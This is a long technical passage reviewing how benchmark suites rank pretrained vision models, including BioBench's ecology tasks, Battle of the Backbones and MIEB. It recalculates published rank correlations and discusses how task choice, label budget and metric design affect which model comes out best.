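Label quality can also change the ranking. On VinDr-CXR, where radiologists labelled every image, DINOv3 pretraining led ImageNet pretraining by about 4 points with ViT-B/16. When the team deliberately corrupted 40% of the positive training labels and a smaller share of the negative ones, DINOv3 fell behind by about 3 points. This matters for applied benchmarks because several large X-ray collections take their labels from software that reads radiologists' reports. The ranking did hold across hospitals when Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained networks on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on two other collections.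 At 512 pixels, DINOv3 pretraining still came first for both architectures.

### Satellite and aerial images

Research on satellite images has gone further in choosing datasets that separate models. Simumba and colleagues started with 35 candidates and kept 19, discarding those on which models performed too similarly. They then fine-tuned 14 pretrained models and ranked them separately for different kinds of task. A large DINOv3 network pretrained on satellite images came first on images with a resolution finer than ten metres but eleventh on tasks that need light outside the visible range. Freezing the backbones changed the ranking considerably.

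*geo-eval-harness* does compare frozen models, and it left out two datasets because most models scored above 95% on them. On the six classification datasets that remained, 73% of single-dataset comparisons between two of the ten best models still had overlapping 95% confidence intervals. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference, especially when both models classify the same images. But they are a reason not to choose between two leading models by their order on one dataset, even one from the right application.

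## BioBench: nine ecology tasks

BioBench is a suite of nine ecology tasks with 3.1 million images. Unlike Fang and colleagues' study of applied datasets, it tests frozen backbones and compares checkpoints rather than training methods. Stevens (2025) evaluated 46 checkpoints from 11 model families and found that ImageNet accuracy poorly predicts their performance on these tasks.

### The tasks and the scoring

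The images come from camera traps, drones, microscopes, web video, photographs taken in the field and photographs of preserved specimens. Most tasks involve naming species, but some involve recognising behaviour, predicting a fish's traits or telling individual whales apart. Identifying whales can help monitor small populations. According to Schlauch's *Where's Whale-Do?*, fewer than 300 beluga whales survive in Alaska's Cook Inlet, and a US government agency tracks them with a yearly photographic survey.

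The table gives the score for random guessing and the range of scores for 11 checkpoints, the best from each family. The last column gives the best published result from a system built for the task, where Stevens lists one.

| Task | Images | Target | Random | Range of 11 models | Best model | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga | Field photographs | Individual whale | 0.1 | 1.7–9.2 | V-JEPA | 66.5 |
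| FishNet | Specimens | Traits | 47.9 | 45.8–75.2 | DINOv2 | 81.7 |
| FungiCLEF | Field photographs | Species | 13.9 | 16.1–51.0 | BioCLIP 2 | – |
| Herbarium19 | Specimens | Species | 0.1 | 12.7–73.1 | BioCLIP 2 | 89.9 (accuracy) |
| iWildCam | Camera traps | Species | 0.5 | 5.4–30.5 | DINOv2 | 66.7 |
| KABR | Drone video | Behaviour | 12.5 | 32.3–59.3 | SigLIP | 65.8 |
| MammalNet | Web video | Behaviour | 8.3 | 30.0–73.9 | SigLIP 2 | 37.8 (macro-accuracy) |
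| Plankton | Micrographs | Species | 2.1 | 2.1–4.2 | DINOv2 | – |
| Pl@ntNet | Field photographs | Species | 0.1 | 9.5–53.8 | BioCLIP 2 | – |

BioCLIP 2 is a CLIP-style network trained on pictures of organisms and their taxonomic names. V-JEPA is a network pretrained on video.

BioBench, from the research group Imageomics, fits a simple classifier to each backbone's features. For Pl@ntNet, Imageomics' *biobench.plantnet* describes a ridge classifier, a linear classifier fitted by least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Training images of rare species get extra weight because a few common plants would otherwise dominate the fit.

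FishNet and FungiCLEF have their own measures. The other seven tasks use macro-F1, which gives rare and common classes equal weight. For class $c$, let $TP_c$ be the number of images that the model correctly assigns to the class, $FP_c$ the number it wrongly assigns to it, and $FN_c$ the number it misses. With $C$ classes,

$$F_{1,c} = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} F_{1,c}$$

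Suppose a camera trap takes 95 pictures of deer and 5 of lynx. A model that answers "deer" every time is 95% accurate. Its F1 is 0.97 for deer but 0 for lynx, so its macro-F1 is 0.49. A second model finds three of the five lynx but mistakes four deer for lynx. Its accuracy falls to 94%, but its F1 for lynx is 0.50 and its macro-F1 is 0.73. An ecologist looking for lynx would prefer the second model.

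The drawback of macro-F1 is noise. If the second model found one more lynx, its macro-F1 would rise from 0.73 to 0.79, while its accuracy would rise by only one point. BioBench therefore calculates bootstrap intervals by repeatedly resampling the test predictions and recalculating the score, but Stevens's table of model scores doesn't include them.

### How well ImageNet predicts BioBench scores

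Stevens fitted a straight line to predict a checkpoint's mean BioBench score from its ImageNet accuracy. The line explains 34% of the variance in that score across the 46 checkpoints, with a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 58%. Spearman's rank correlation between the two measures is 0.55 (0.45 to 0.64) across all checkpoints and 0.42 (0.15 to 0.65) among those above 75% on ImageNet.

The drop from 0.55 to 0.42 is weak evidence that ImageNet becomes less useful above 75%. The second interval is wide enough to contain the first, and removing the weakest models tends to lower a rank correlation by itself. Both intervals may also be too narrow, because checkpoints from the same family resemble each other and 46 of them provide less evidence than 46 unrelated models.

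The paper also reports the drop inconsistently. One passage says rho falls from 0.82 to 0.55 above the 75% threshold, but elsewhere 0.55 is the value for all 46 checkpoints. The introduction's value of below 0.25 refers to three individual tasks, not the mean. It names these tasks as Pl@ntNet, KABR and FishNet, but the figure it cites shows Herbarium19, iWildCam and Beluga. The values 0.55 and 0.42 are the safest to use because only they have confidence intervals.

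### The share of misranked pairs

Stevens concludes from these correlations that the model with the higher ImageNet accuracy is worse on BioBench about 22% of the time, or 30% of the time above the threshold. Both figures come from the formula ½(1 − ρ).

That formula is exact for Kendall's tau when there are no ties, because tau, unlike Spearman's rho, counts pairs. For example, if two rankings of four models differ only in the order of the middle two, they disagree about one pair in six, or 17%, but rho is 0.8, so the formula gives 10%.

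Converting rho into a share of pairs requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. If ImageNet and BioBench scores follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation $r$, then

$$\rho = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{2}, \qquad \text{share misranked} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

For all checkpoints, a rho of 0.55 then gives an $r$ of about 0.57 and a misranked share of 31% (27% to 35% over the interval for rho). For checkpoints above the threshold, a rho of 0.42 gives a share of 36% (27% to 45%). These shares are new calculations from the published correlations and don't appear in Stevens's paper.

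The normal assumption is only an approximation, though the straight-line fit implies almost the same $r$ (the square root of 0.34 is 0.58). Counting the misranked pairs among the 46 checkpoints would avoid the assumption. The correction raises the estimated number of misranked pairs from about 230 to about 320 out of 1,035, so ImageNet is probably a worse guide than the paper claims.

For the 11 checkpoints in the table, though, ImageNet scores predict BioBench scores well. The published scores give a rho of about 0.92, and SigLIP 2 comes first on both benchmarks. Most of the disagreement must therefore involve the other 35 checkpoints. Some of the agreement may come from picking the best checkpoint in each family, which leaves out weaker ones that do well on one benchmark and badly on the other.

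### Which model is best

BioBench's own ranking is uncertain near the top. The next table gives the mean BioBench scores of the six models that score above 75% on ImageNet, with two alternative means for each model calculated from the published task scores.

| Model | ImageNet | All nine tasks | Without MammalNet | Without Beluga and Plankton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 88.9 | 43.5 | 39.8 | 54.9 |
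| SigLIP | 87.8 | 42.0 | 39.0 | 52.9 |
| DINOv2 | 86.7 | 41.7 | 39.8 | 52.4 |
| BioCLIP 2 | 80.0 | 41.7 | 41.2 | 52.7 |
| AIMv2 | 86.7 | 36.9 | 33.0 | 46.7 |
| CLIP | 83.9 | 36.7 | 33.5 | 46.3 |

The top four models are within 1.8 points of each other, and their order depends heavily on MammalNet. SigLIP 2 beats DINOv2 by 16.8 points on that task, which equals its total lead across all nine tasks. Without MammalNet, the two tie and BioCLIP 2 comes first. MammalNet is also the only task whose images were scraped from the web, so SigLIP 2's first place overall depends on the task closest in origin to ImageNet.

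If the nine tasks are treated as a random sample of ecology tasks, the standard error of SigLIP 2's 1.8-point lead over BioCLIP 2 is about 4 points, so a different set of nine could easily put BioCLIP 2 ahead. More test images wouldn't fix this uncertainty, because it comes from the choice of tasks.

SigLIP 2 and SigLIP both beat CLIP on all nine tasks, so either is a safer first choice than CLIP for a new ecology project.

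The task scores are more useful than the mean for choosing between the four leaders. BioCLIP 2 scores 12.0 points higher than SigLIP 2 on fungi, 7.9 on herbarium specimens and 5.9 on plants in the field. SigLIP 2 leads by 10.4 points on KABR, the drone videos of animal behaviour. BioCLIP 2 is the better starting point for a botanist, while SigLIP 2 or SigLIP is probably better for someone studying behaviour.

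### Plankton and belugas

Dropping two of the nine tasks, Plankton and Beluga, leaves the order of the 11 models unchanged. Plankton shows a clear floor effect. Random guessing and MegaDescriptor (a network made for recognising individual animals) both score 2.1, and the other ten models score between 3.2 and 4.2. The four leading models differ by at most 0.3 points on Plankton, which changes their nine-task means by about 0.03.

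Beluga scores are also very low, but they may still be informative. V-JEPA scores 9.2 and MegaDescriptor 8.0, well ahead of the other nine models, which score between 1.7 and 4.6. MegaDescriptor's relatively good result on whales fits its purpose. The two models rank ninth and tenth over the whole suite, so someone choosing a backbone for whale identification by BioBench mean would probably pass over both.

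The images aren't impossible to classify. The specialised beluga system scored 66.5, although differences in the test protocol may account for part of its lead. *Planktonzilla* (Contreras, Valenzuela and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on a large collection of plankton images and reached a macro-F1 of 73.4 for species. BioCLIP, the predecessor of BioCLIP 2, scored 0.4 without labelled examples and 21.5 with five per class.

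Freezing the backbone doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for plankton. In *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, Nieto Juscafresa, Mazcuñán Herreros and Sullivan (2026) fitted linear probes to a frozen image-generating network, which did better than DINOv3 and competed with networks trained end to end. But the generating network had been trained on plankton images, which gave it an advantage over DINOv3. Panaïotis, Amblard and colleagues (2026) likewise emphasize features over classifier complexity in the abstract of *Benchmark of plankton images classification*. So a simple probe can work if the backbone has learned the right features, but general pretraining may not teach them.

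BioBench's plankton scores are still surprisingly low. BioCLIP scores 3.8 on the plankton task with a full training set, but 21.5 on the Planktonzilla test with only five labelled images per class. The comparison is weak evidence because the two tests use different images and classes, but it is a reason to check BioBench's probe and data split before attributing the low scores to the backbones.

For belugas, the classifier may be part of the problem. BioBench's code finds the photographs whose feature vectors are closest to the test photograph's and predicts the whale that appears most often among them, without training a probe. The documentation describes one neighbour, but the code uses five. A whale with only two other photographs can therefore get at most two votes, and it loses if three neighbours show another whale, even when the closest match is correct. Macro-F1 gives rarely photographed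 whales as much weight as the others, so these errors could lower the score considerably.

Systems built to identify individual animals learn features that distinguish one animal from another. Stewart (2024) describes a single network trained on 225,000 images of 37,000 animals from 49 species, with a loss function designed for identifying individuals. Training a network to name species does little to encourage it to keep such details, since two belugas should get the same label.

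Whether frozen features are a fair test depends on whether the user plans to fine-tune the model. According to the project's own description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *biobench*, people who download a vision model will probably not fine-tune it. For them, a score of 4 on belugas is useful as a warning not to rely on the model, but it doesn't help anyone decide which model to fine-tune.

Frozen features do much better on other ecological tasks. On KABR, the best frozen model scores 59.3, only 6.5 points below the specialised system. *How many labels do you need?* (2026) tested models on underwater photographs with and without fish. A linear probe on DINOv2 had the highest macro-F1, at 0.70, beating both LoRA and full fine-tuning while training only 1,538 weights. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) lists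 further successes with plants, farmland and camera traps. However, fine-tuning may matter more for recognising a particular whale, since deciding whether a picture contains a fish is a much coarser task.

BioBench could make its beluga task more informative while keeping frozen features. Using only the nearest neighbour would remove the problem with voting. Giving credit when the correct whale is among the ten closest matches would probably spread out the scores and would suit biologists who check a short list of candidates by eye.

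### DINOv3 and other newer models

BioBench's published results include DINOv2 but not DINOv3. In *BioBench Leaderboard*, Stevens and Gu (2025) promise continuous updates with new models, and the example configuration in Imageomics' *Guide* includes DINOv3, PE-core and BioCLIP 2.5. But as of December 2026, these three models seem to have no public BioBench scores. The suite therefore can't yet help someone choose between DINOv3 and PE-core.

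Other tests give some idea of how DINOv3 might do. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) grouped animal pictures by their features and measured how well the groups matched the species. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best DINOv3 result was 0.961 for birds and 0.954 for mammals, compared with 0.903 and 0.855 for DINOv2. DINOv3 may therefore improve on DINOv2's iWildCam score, the highest of the 11 models. Its beluga score is harder to guess, because clustering by species doesn't require telling individuals apart.

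The *Model Card for BioCLIP 2.5 Huge* compares several of these models on five datasets, two of which are also in BioBench. The averages are 61.0 for BioCLIP 2.5, 57.5 for BioCLIP 2, 48.6 for DINOv3 and 46.6 for SigLIP 2. These scores aren't comparable with BioBench's because the protocols differ. For example, BioCLIP 2 scores 48.6 on Herbarium19 in the model card and 73.1 in BioBench.

The choice of datasets also affects how the models rank. SigLIP 2 is 10.9 points behind BioCLIP 2 in the model card but 1.8 points ahead in BioBench, where it scores higher on the two behaviour tasks. Imageomics develops both BioBench and the BioCLIP models, so it would be useful for an outside group to run DINOv3, PE-core and BioCLIP 2.5 on all nine tasks.

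## Large comparisons of pretrained vision models

BioBench and ImageNet rank models differently, which raises the question of how many kinds of task a suite needs. Almost any small set of tasks would be enough if models that did well on one task did well on all of them, but no suite could replace testing on the task of interest if every task had a different best model. Two large comparisons of pretrained models, from 2023 and 2025, seem to support opposite answers.

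### Battle of the Backbones

*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 20 released checkpoints in over 1,500 training runs. Some networks were trained on ImageNet's labels, some on captions, as CLIP is, and others with self-supervised methods such as DINO and MAE. MAE trains a network to fill in hidden parts of a picture. The comparison also included MiDaS, which estimates how far away everything in a picture is, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. It mostly left out networks larger than ConvNeXt-Base, a mid-sized convolutional network, to match the computing resources most users have.

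The comparison tested ordinary classification on six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays. The models also had to find and outline objects, classify sketches and other unusual versions of ImageNet's classes, and detect real cars after training on video game images. Eight retrieval datasets tested whether a model produces similar features for similar pictures, such as photographs of the same Oxford building. The team froze the models in some tests and fine-tuned them in others.

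To combine such different measures, Goldblum and colleagues converted each score $x$ to a z-score,

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of all the models' scores in that test. This stops datasets with widely spread scores from dominating the ranking. The drawback is that small differences, some of which may be noise, can count as much as large ones. After fine-tuning, the pretrained models' scores span only 2.5 points on the chest X-rays but 39 on Aircraft. Z-scores also depend on which models take part, because one very weak model raises $\sigma$ and squeezes the others together.

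The table shows the top three models for each kind of task. Unless marked otherwise, ConvNeXt and SwinV2 (a transformer that processes an image in small windows) were pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21k.

| Task | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | SwinV2-B | CLIP ViT-B | ConvNeXt-B |
| Detection and segmentation | ConvNeXt-B | SwinV2-B | ConvNeXt-B (ImageNet-1k) |
| Retrieval | ConvNeXt-B | SwinV2-B | CLIP ViT-B |
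| Classifying unfamiliar kinds of image | ConvNeXt-B | SwinV2-B | CLIP ViT-B |
| Detecting real cars | ConvNeXt-B (ImageNet-1k) | ConvNeXt-T (ImageNet-1k) | ConvNeXt-B |
| All tasks | ConvNeXt-B | SwinV2-B | CLIP ViT-B |

The comparison ranks released checkpoints rather than training methods. Supervised networks ranked highest largely because their released versions were pretrained on more data. Among models with similar amounts of pretraining data, self-supervised and caption-trained models did better than supervised ones at classification and retrieval.

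Spearman's rho between two kinds of task was typically above 0.8, and Goldblum and colleagues concluded that the best backbones tend to be good at everything. Retrieval was the exception. Its correlation with classification was only 0.49, though this rose to 0.8 when they left out MiDaS and MAE.

MAE's results suggest that the evaluation method caused some of that disagreement. The base-size MAE and DINO networks both score 83.4% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, but with a linear probe MAE scores 67.7% and DINO 77.3%. The retrieval tests used frozen features, as linear probes do, so they exposed a weakness in MAE that doesn't show up after fine-tuning.

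Model rankings can also differ between datasets even when they correlate highly between kinds of task. Across the 23 pretrained checkpoints that the team fine-tuned for classification, the rho calculated from the published scores is 0.78 between CIFAR-100 and Flowers but −0.32 between CIFAR-100 and EuroSAT. SwinV2-B leads on ImageNet and ties with ConvNeXt-B for first on Flowers, while four other checkpoints each lead on one of the remaining four datasets. ConvNeXt-B ranks first overall but thirteenth on Aircraft. Some of these differences may come from tuning, since the team tried only a few settings for each model.

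The 2023 winners are no longer the best choices for most purposes. Siméoni and colleagues compared a supervised ConvNeXt-B with one they trained to imitate the largest DINOv3 model. The DINOv3-trained network scores 46.3 on ADE20K segmentation, against 26.5 for the supervised one, and leads by 77.2% to 57.3% on artistic renditions of ImageNet's classes. The supervised network still leads on ordinary ImageNet photographs at 256 pixels, by 89.3% to 88.5%, but falls behind at 512. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues fine-tuned both types on chest X-rays at 224 pixels, DINOv3 pretraining led by no more than 1.2 points on any of seven datasets. CLIP has also been overtaken, at least in ecology, where SigLIP and SigLIP 2 beat it on every BioBench task.

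Goldblum and colleagues found that performance correlated more strongly with model size for Vision Transformers (rho of 0.58) than for convolutional networks (0.35), so they warned that transformers might pull ahead at very large scales. The largest DINOv3 model is a Vision Transformer far larger than any network they tested.

### The Massive Image Embedding Benchmark

Xiao, Chung and colleagues (2025) evaluated 50 models on 130 tasks in *MIEB* (Massive Image Embedding Benchmark), without changing the models' weights. An embedding is a feature vector. The tasks fall into eight categories and include linear probing, clustering and zero-shot classification, as well as finding the right page in a set of documents, answering questions about pictures, and judging how similar two sentences are when the model sees them only as images.

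Some of the models are built on multimodal language models, which process text and images. The table compares three of these (Voyage-multimodal-3, E5-V and VLM2Vec) with three CLIP-style networks. Each category has its own measure, scored from 0 to 100.

| Model | Linear probing | Clustering | Retrieval | Documents | Visual questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage-multimodal-3 | 71.3 | 82.4 | 38.8 | 71.1 | 48.6 | 62.5 |
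| E5-V | 74.5 | 70.0 | 34.0 | 62.7 | 51.9 | 58.2 |
| SigLIP (so400m) | 84.6 | 82.1 | 40.8 | 56.4 | 46.3 | 57.1 |
| OpenCLIP (bigG) | 83.6 | 85.6 | 41.5 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 54.2 |
| EVA-CLIP (bigE-plus) | 86.0 | 92.4 | 40.1 | 32.3 | 39.4 | 53.5 |
| VLM2Vec (full) | 62.0 | 70.7 | 27.6 | 49.8 | 62.1 | 50.4 |

No model leads in every category. Voyage-multimodal-3 ranks first overall but eighteenth in linear probing among the 20 best models. EVA-CLIP ranks first in linear probing but sixteenth on documents. DINOv2 is the best at retrieving pictures of the same bird species, but its similarity scores for sentences shown as images are close to random.

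The overall score also depends on how the tasks are grouped, because it is the plain mean of ten category scores. Two of these categories cover languages other than English, and they make up a fifth of the score although they contain five of the 130 tasks. Without them, E5-V drops from second place to joint seventh.

The models rank similarly on similar tasks. For the 20 best models, the published scores give a rho of 0.97 between linear probing and zero-shot classification, but −0.15 between linear probing and document tasks, and −0.72 between linear probing and visual question answering. The negative values exaggerate the conflict between tasks, because a model that did badly on both tasks in a pair would probably not have made the top 20.

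The probes use 16 labelled images per class. Xiao and colleagues varied this number on several representative models and found that the models ranked in the same order with anything from 8 to 256 labels per class. This held for a group of datasets with fine classes and for a group with coarse classes, which includes CIFAR-10. The ranking could still change with full training sets, as it did for some of the older networks that Radford and colleagues tested.

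Many of the 130 tasks were redundant. Xiao and colleagues therefore built a smaller version, MIEB-lite. They removed tasks whose results correlated strongly with those of other tasks, grouped tasks by similarity, and kept a selection from every category. Well-established tasks, such as the datasets used for linear probing, were among the most redundant. MIEB-lite has 51 tasks and cuts the time needed to evaluate E5-V from 264 GPU hours to 46.

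Across 38 models, average scores on the full suite and the 51-task version correlate with a rho of 0.992. The correlation is this high partly because the full suite includes those 51 tasks, and because the team chose them using existing models' scores. A stricter test would use models released after the tasks were chosen. Agreement is still good but weaker near the top. The same ten models lead both versions, but rho among them is about 0.93, and E5-V falls from second to fourth.

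### A separate search for each dataset

*Vision Backbone Efficient Selection for Image Classification in Low-Data Regimes* (Guerin, Bansal et al., 2025) proposes selecting a backbone without a general ranking. The method picks a backbone at random from a public library of 1,322, downloads it, fits a logistic regression to its features and records the accuracy on validation images. It repeats this until time runs out, then keeps the most accurate backbone.

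They tested the method with ten labelled images per class on CIFAR-10, Flowers, EuroSAT and the German traffic signs dataset (GTSRB). After ten minutes on one graphics card, it usually beat the three overall winners of *Battle of the Backbones*. The table gives its approximate lead, in percentage points, after an hour.

| Dataset | Over ConvNeXt-B | Over SwinV2-B | Over CLIP ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
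| GTSRB | 20 | 22 | 7 |
| Flowers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| EuroSAT | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.5 | 2 | 4.5 |

Even the ranking of the three recommended models depends on the dataset. CLIP ViT-B is at least 13 points ahead of the other two on traffic signs, but the worst of the three on Flowers and CIFAR-10.

Architecture names are not a reliable guide either. Several ResNet-50 checkpoints, all trained with ImageNet's labels, scored very differently on traffic signs and satellite images. Trying the largest or smallest backbones first worked worse than random order. Alternating between backbones with different pretraining data generally worked better, though not on EuroSAT. The earlier version, *Vision Backbone Efficient Selection for Image Classification in Low-Data Regimes* (2024), reports in an appendix that this advantage held on traffic signs with 5 to 40 labels per class.

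These results don't prove that every dataset needs its own model. The library includes networks with over a billion weights, far larger than the three winners from 2023, so the top model in a newer general ranking might have been a better choice for all four datasets. It would be fairest to compare the search, on each dataset, with the single backbone that has the best average over the other three. Guerin and colleagues have published every backbone's scores, so anyone could make this comparison.

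The search also needs labelled images for validation, and the description of the experiments doesn't give their number. With only ten images per class for CIFAR-10, or 100 in total, an accuracy of 95% would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. That is as large as some of the gains in the table, and a search through hundreds of backbones could easily pick one that scored well by chance.

### Why the correlations differ

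Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from the models they compare. Suppose a model's score on a task is the sum of its general quality $g$ and a separate strength or weakness $e$ on that task. If general quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma_g$ across the models, and the task-specific part has a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$ and is independent from task to task, the correlation between two tasks is

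$$r = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

If $\sigma_e$ is 4 points and the models range from poor to excellent, with a $\sigma_g$ of 10 points, the correlation is 0.86. If only similarly good models remain and $\sigma_g$ is 3 points, the correlation falls to 0.36, even though the tasks are the same and a typical model is as uneven as before.

The retrieval results in *Battle of the Backbones* show this effect. Across 29 checkpoints, the published scores for retrieving bird species and Oxford buildings have a rank correlation (rho) of 0.80. Rho is only 0.29 among the 12 checkpoints with the best bird scores, but it is also only 0.45 among the other 17, so the drop comes from the narrower range of scores, not from anything special about strong models. These estimates are rough because the groups are small. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use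 at least ten models, and gives a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation across 15 models when the true correlation is near zero.

A high correlation can therefore come mostly from agreement about which models are weakest. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) tested four vision networks in two robot-control models of different sizes. Rho between the two rankings was 0.8 on one set of tasks and 1.0 on another, largely because the same network always came last. The best network changed with model size on the first set and depended on the random seed on the second. BioBench's correlation with ImageNet also fell when Stevens left out the weaker checkpoints.

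Removing models can raise a correlation. Leaving out MiDaS and MAE did so because they were weak at retrieval but not at classification. The variety of models matters as well as their range of quality. Siméoni and colleagues report results for 13 checkpoints of different sizes. Among the eight DINOv2 and DINOv3 checkpoints, accuracy on ObjectNet (everyday objects in unusual positions) and segmentation scores on ADE20K have a rho of 0.90, mainly because larger networks do better at both. Adding the five SigLIP 2 and PE-core checkpoints reduces rho to 0.01. The large SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 networks are almost tied on ObjectNet, at 75.0% and 74.8%, but DINOv3 leads by 11 points on ADE20K and by 42 at retrieving Oxford buildings.

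The claim that strong models do well on nearly every task holds best when comparing models that differ greatly in size or age, or that come from the same family. The task matters more when choosing between the leading models of different families.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how many tasks a suite needs. Averaging $T$ tasks divides $\sigma_e^2$ by $T$, so two suites of $T$ different tasks each would correlate at

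$$r_T = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2/T}$$

With the numbers above, two tasks are enough for a correlation of 0.9 when the models vary widely in quality, but 16 are needed when they are similarly good. *STRABLE* (2026), a tabular-data benchmark, derives a related result for large suites. The disagreement between two independent suites shrinks exponentially as they grow, at a rate set by the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart.

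Both results depend on each new task adding new information. Ten more sets of web photographs would add little if the same models did best on all of them, as the redundancy in MIEB suggests. A suite for comparing today's leading models would gain more from a few sets of documents, street scenes or microscope images, provided its users care about such tasks.

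## How the suites differ in design

Besides choosing varied tasks, a suite's designers decide how many labels to allow, whether to train the models' weights, how to choose the training settings and how to combine many scores into one. All of these decisions affect the suite's ranking. The table compares five suites. For the twelve small datasets, it shows the setup used in the DINOv3 comparison.

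| | Twelve small datasets | VTAB | Few-label suite | Applied datasets | BioBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Web photographs | Photographs, satellite and medical images, synthetic scenes | Six of VTAB's datasets | Camera traps, medical images, microscopes, farms, satellites | Camera traps, drones, microscopes, specimens, web video |
| Tasks | Recognition | Recognition, counting, position, distance | Recognition, counting, distance | Recognition, grading disease | Species, individuals, behaviour, traits |
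| Label budget | Full training sets | 1,000 per task | 1 to 80 per class | Full training sets | Full training sets |
| Weights | Frozen | Usually fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | Frozen |
| Metric | Accuracy | Accuracy | Accuracy | Accuracy, kappa, macro-F1 or AUROC | Mostly macro-F1 |
| Summary score | Mean | Mean | Mean and mean rank | None | Mean |
| Reported uncertainty | None | Bootstrap intervals from three runs | None in the main results | Error bars in an appendix | Bootstrap intervals, but not in the table of scores |
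| What it ranks | Checkpoints | Pretraining methods, now mostly fine-tuning methods | Semi-supervised methods | Architectures | Checkpoints |

*Battle of the Backbones* and MIEB, the two larger comparisons, also rank checkpoints. *Battle of the Backbones* combines z-scores from frozen and fine-tuned tests, and MIEB averages ten category scores from frozen models.

### Variety of tasks

A varied suite covers more of the situations in which people use models, but it may not need many tasks. Zhai and colleagues ranked their methods on every set of five VTAB tasks and compared each ranking with the full suite's. The best set (counting, maze distances, pets, tumour tissue and scenes) had a Kendall's tau of 0.965 with the full suite. Several quite different sets did almost as well, as long as they mixed domains.

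To check that these sets weren't tailored to the methods in the study, the team left out two methods at a time and chose five tasks using the others. The two omitted methods ranked in the same order on the five tasks as on the full suite 96% of the time. That figure is probably too high for strong models, because the methods ranged from very weak to good, and the team warns that five tasks may not separate similar methods.

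The choice of tasks matters more when a suite has fewer of them. Dehghani and colleagues ranked more than 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, using each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six models came first on at least one set.

Designers can also choose tasks for which little data exists. For *Low-Resource Vision Challenges for Foundation Models*, Zhang, Doughty and Snoek (2024) looked for types of image that are scarce online and chose circuit diagrams, historic maps and mechanical drawings. A model has to pick a circuit's function from 32 options, match an old city map with a modern satellite image, and match a drawing with a picture of the part. The training sets contain 154 diagrams, 102 pairs of maps and 300 pairs of drawings. Together with the validation and test images, this was all the free material the team could find.

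No model led on all three tasks. Without any training on the tasks, ImageBind, which learned from images paired with several other kinds of data, named 19.3% of the circuits correctly. CLIP ranked the right satellite image first for 31.3% of the maps. DINOv2 ranked the right match first for 15.9% of the drawings and parts, but for only 1.5% of the maps. Training didn't always help. Fine-tuning all of ImageBind's weights on the 154 diagrams lowered its accuracy to 13.2%.

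Scarce images are less likely to be in a model's pretraining data, and the low scores leave plenty of room for improvement. But scarcity also keeps the test sets small. With 409 test maps, CLIP's 3.2-point lead over ImageBind has a z-score of only about 1.0 in an unpaired test, and more maps would be hard to find.

### Number and similarity of classes

Many practical problems have ten classes or fewer, but models tend to score more alike when there are few classes. In *Few-Class Arena*, Cao, Jain and colleagues (2024) studied this in 1,591 training and test runs. They tested ResNets of several sizes on random subsets of ImageNet's classes, drawing five subsets for each number of classes. When they trained the networks only on the subset's classes, accuracy rose as the number of classes fell. With only a few classes, larger networks were no longer consistently better than smaller ones.

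CIFAR-100 gave a similar result. Four networks trained on all 100 classes scored between 32.5% and 76.1%, though most of that gap came from one Vision Transformer's very low score. The same four designs scored between 95.3% and 96.3% when trained and tested on only two classes, and the small ResNet-18 scored highest.

For networks trained on all 100 classes, however, testing on fewer classes didn't make the task easier. ResNet-18 scored 76.1% on the full set and 75.0% on two classes. Accuracy also varied more from one subset to another. Both results would follow if the networks could still answer with any of the original classes. Two random classes would then be as hard on average as all 100, but the average over two would be noisier. Anyone building a suite from a few classes should therefore try several selections.

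The similarity of the classes matters too. Cao and colleagues measure it with a score called SimSS, which uses CLIP or DINOv2 features to compare images. For each image $i$, let $S_{\text{own}}(i)$ be its average similarity to other images in its class and $S_{\text{near}}(i)$ its average similarity to images in the nearest other class. For $n$ images,

$$\text{SimSS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{S_{\text{own}}(i) - S_{\text{near}}(i)}{\max\big(S_{\text{own}}(i),\, S_{\text{near}}(i)\big)}$$

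The score is high when the classes are compact and far apart. Across ImageNet subsets of 2 to 100 classes, its correlation with the accuracy of ResNets trained on the subset was 0.90 using CLIP's features and 0.88 using DINOv2's. Part of this correlation may reflect the number of classes, since a subset with more classes is more likely to contain two similar ones.

A designer could use SimSS to find confusable classes before training anything. But if classes are chosen because CLIP confuses them, the resulting benchmark would put CLIP at a disadvantage. SimSS also predicts how hard a dataset is, which isn't the same as how well the dataset separates models.

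### Room above the best score and above chance

Whether a dataset is saturated depends on the protocol as well as the images. Nine of the ten networks that Cao and colleagues trained on the German traffic signs scored between 99.3% and 99.9%, so the dataset is saturated as a test of fully trained networks. It is still useful for comparing networks with frozen weights, since DINOv2 and PE-core differ by 16.6 points in that setting.

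A dataset with low scores doesn't necessarily have room for improvement, so Fang and colleagues looked for better results from other systems. Zhai and colleagues made a similar comparison afterward. Their best network trained on full training sets scored 8.6 points below the best published result on CIFAR-100, so it still had room to improve there.

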